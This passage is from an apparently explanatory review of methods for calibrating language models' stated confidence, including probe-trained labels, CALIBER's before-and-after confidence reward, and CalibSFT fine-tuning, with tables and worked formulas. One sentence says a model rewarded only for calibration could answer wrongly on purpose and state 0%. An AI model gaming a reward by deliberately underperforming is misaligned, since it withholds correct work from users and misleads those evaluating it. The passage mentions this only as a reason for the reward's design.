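Here wₜ is greater than 1 for the tokens of the final number and 1 elsewhere. The table compares the result for Qwen3-14B with several alternatives, including ConfTuner, which trains only the final number, using a version of the Brier score.

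| Stated number | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | Other three datasets, ECE | Other three datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original, relabelled with isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on the share of right answers to each question | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on the probe's score for each response | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
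| Trained on the probe's average score for each question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |

Training on the probe's scores improved both calibration and discrimination, on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, too little to explain the change. When the researchers skipped step 3 and trained on the original numbers, average ECE on the other datasets stayed at 0.522. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions. Training on MMLU lowered ECE from 0.085 to 0.023 on that benchmark and from 0.127 to about 0.057 on the harder MMLU-Pro.

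Training on the probe's scores worked better than training on the actual share of right answers, which is surprising because the actual share was the more accurate label for the training questions. To find out why, Xi and colleagues built labels that kept the probe's ranking of the responses but took their values from the actual shares. These labels brought ECE on the other datasets down to 0.145, most of the way to the probe's 0.113. Labels with the probe's values and the actual ranking left it at 0.233. Their explanation is that the probe calculates its score from the model's activations, so the model can learn to reproduce it. The actual shares also vary for reasons those activations don't reflect, and the model can only memorize that part question by question.

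However, ConfTuner, which was trained directly on correctness, ranked answers to unfamiliar questions better than either probe method, which suggests that the probe isn't essential. But its stated confidence was less consistent. Among responses that also stated a confidence inside the trace, the final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on individual probe scores.

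### One number before the trace and another after

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that a single number has to answer two different questions. Before the trace, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem. Afterwards, it can judge the particular answer it has reached. If x is the question, r the trace and a the answer, the two quantities are

before = P(right | x)

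after = P(right | x, r, a)

A model's ideal confidence before an attempt is the average of its ideal confidence afterwards, taken over all the traces and answers it might produce. If a model solves a problem in 75% of its attempts, it should ideally state 75% before each one. Afterwards, it might state 95% when its working checks out and 15% when it has run into a contradiction. If three quarters of the attempts fall in the first group, the average is still 75%.

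CALIBER trains the model to write both numbers, using reinforcement learning. For each question, the model makes several attempts. Let c be 1 if an attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let s be the share of attempts that are right. The reward for an attempt is

reward = c + f + [1 − (before − s)²] + [1 − (after − c)²]

where f is 1 if the response has the required format. Responses with the wrong format earn nothing. The term c is there because a model rewarded only for calibration could give wrong answers on purpose and state 0%.

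If six of eight attempts are right, the target for the first number is 0.75 in all eight. The target for the second is 1 in the six right attempts and 0 in the two wrong ones. A final confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 on a right answer and 0.19 on a wrong one.

Finlay and colleagues describe it as a mismatch to train the first number on the outcome of a single attempt. The mismatch is milder than it sounds, as expanding the square shows:

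average of (before − c)² = (before − s)² + s(1 − s)

The last term doesn't depend on the stated number, so the best value to state is s under either target. Using the shared target mainly removes noise from the reward. The choice of target matters more for the second number, because if s were its target too, training would not reward the model for lowering its confidence after a failed attempt.

Training has two stages, both starting from a model that has already learned the format. The first rewards only the format and the number before the trace. The second adds rewards for the answer and the number after it. Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with methods that state confidence only once, using the same training procedure for all.

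On BigMathDigits, a set of mathematics problems, CALIBER's 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best of those methods. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the best. The 30-billion-parameter model had the best ECE there but not the best Brier score or AUROC. Among unfamiliar tasks, CALIBER had the best ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA but did not lead on SimpleQA. Matching each number to its own target helped most on these tasks.

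### The habit of stating high numbers

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from each of three openly available models. Fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers had one of a few high values.

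The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, a reinforcement learning method whose reward is c − (confidence − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve. The entropy of the confidence tokens helps explain why. It stayed low throughout training, so the model kept choosing among a handful of values. Shifting between those values made it better calibrated, but it did not learn to give its wrong answers lower confidence. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the MinervaMath benchmark than on Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

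Wang and colleagues derived how strongly training pushes the model towards each value. If the model states value i with probability πᵢ, that value earns an average reward uᵢ, and ū is the average reward over all the values it states, then

push towards value i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

Suppose the right confidence is 0.5, but the model states 0.95 in 98% of responses and 0.5 in the other 2%. Under a squared-error penalty, 0.95 scores −0.4525 on average and 0.5 scores −0.25. The push towards 0.5 is its probability times its advantage over the model's average score, which is 0.02 × 0.198, or about 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.051, nearly 13 times as strong. There is also an 85% chance that none of eight sampled responses would state 0.5, leaving training no such response to reinforce.

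Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times. Let q be the share of right answers.
2. Each response gets a new confidence, halfway between q and its own outcome: ½q + ½c.
3. The researchers select equal numbers of responses for each confidence value. Otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
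4. The model trains on the confidence tokens of all the selected responses, but on the reasoning and answers of the right ones only. It can then learn to give its mistakes low confidence without learning to repeat them.

The two parts of the training objective have equal weight:

loss = ½ × (reasoning and answer loss, right responses) + ½ × (confidence loss, all responses)

If 30 of the 50 responses are right, q is 0.6. Right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average over all 50 is still 0.6. When a trace is informative, the mixed target keeps the model's confidence too close to q. If the model can tell from a trace that its answer has a 90% chance of being right, the best confidence under this target is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.75, which is too low. Reinforcement learning on actual outcomes can correct this later, and by then the model states a wide enough range of numbers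 for the reward to take effect.

Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT before each of five reinforcement learning methods, on 16 benchmarks including familiar mathematics and unfamiliar general reasoning. With all five methods, starting from the CalibSFT model instead of the original model reduced calibration error and improved discrimination, at similar accuracy. After reinforcement learning, confidence was less concentrated on a few values, and average confidence followed accuracy more closely across benchmarks. CalibSFT also worked with other model families and formats for stating confidence.

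### What the untrained number leaves out

These results are good evidence that, without training, a model's stated confidence omits information the model has by the end of its trace, at least on questions of knowledge. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, relabelling the original numbers hardly changed AUROC, while training on the probe's scores raised it from 0.825 to 0.928 on TriviaQA. The trained model had no access to the probe when it answered, so it must have worked out a better number from the question and its own trace.

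Trace length and hedging don't fully account for the missing information. Xi and colleagues also trained a classifier on trace length, hesitation words, token probabilities and the original stated number. It did fairly well on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.858, but on the other datasets its AUROC was 0.697, slightly worse than the stated number alone.

Most of the information, however, is about the question rather than the particular answer. When Xi and colleagues compared only responses to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. Choosing the response with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. For Qwen3, averaging the probe's scores over all responses to a question also gave training labels at least as good as the individual scores. In Finlay and colleagues' terms,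 the probe mostly estimates the quantity that belongs before the trace.

The model may therefore have had much of this information before it began to reason, as Kadavath and colleagues' question-only classifier also suggests. In Gemma 4, however, Kumaran found that the AUROC of a probe for correctness rose from 0.53 at the end of the question to 0.66 after the answer. This is little evidence about what reasoning adds, because the model produced no reasoning trace and had not yet seen the answer options at the first measurement. Applying the same probe immediately before and after a long trace would be a more direct test.

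The probe has other limits. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. It also missed confident misconceptions. When the model chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered, the probe's confidence averaged 0.67. Training on the probe's scores did not teach the model to recognize these errors.
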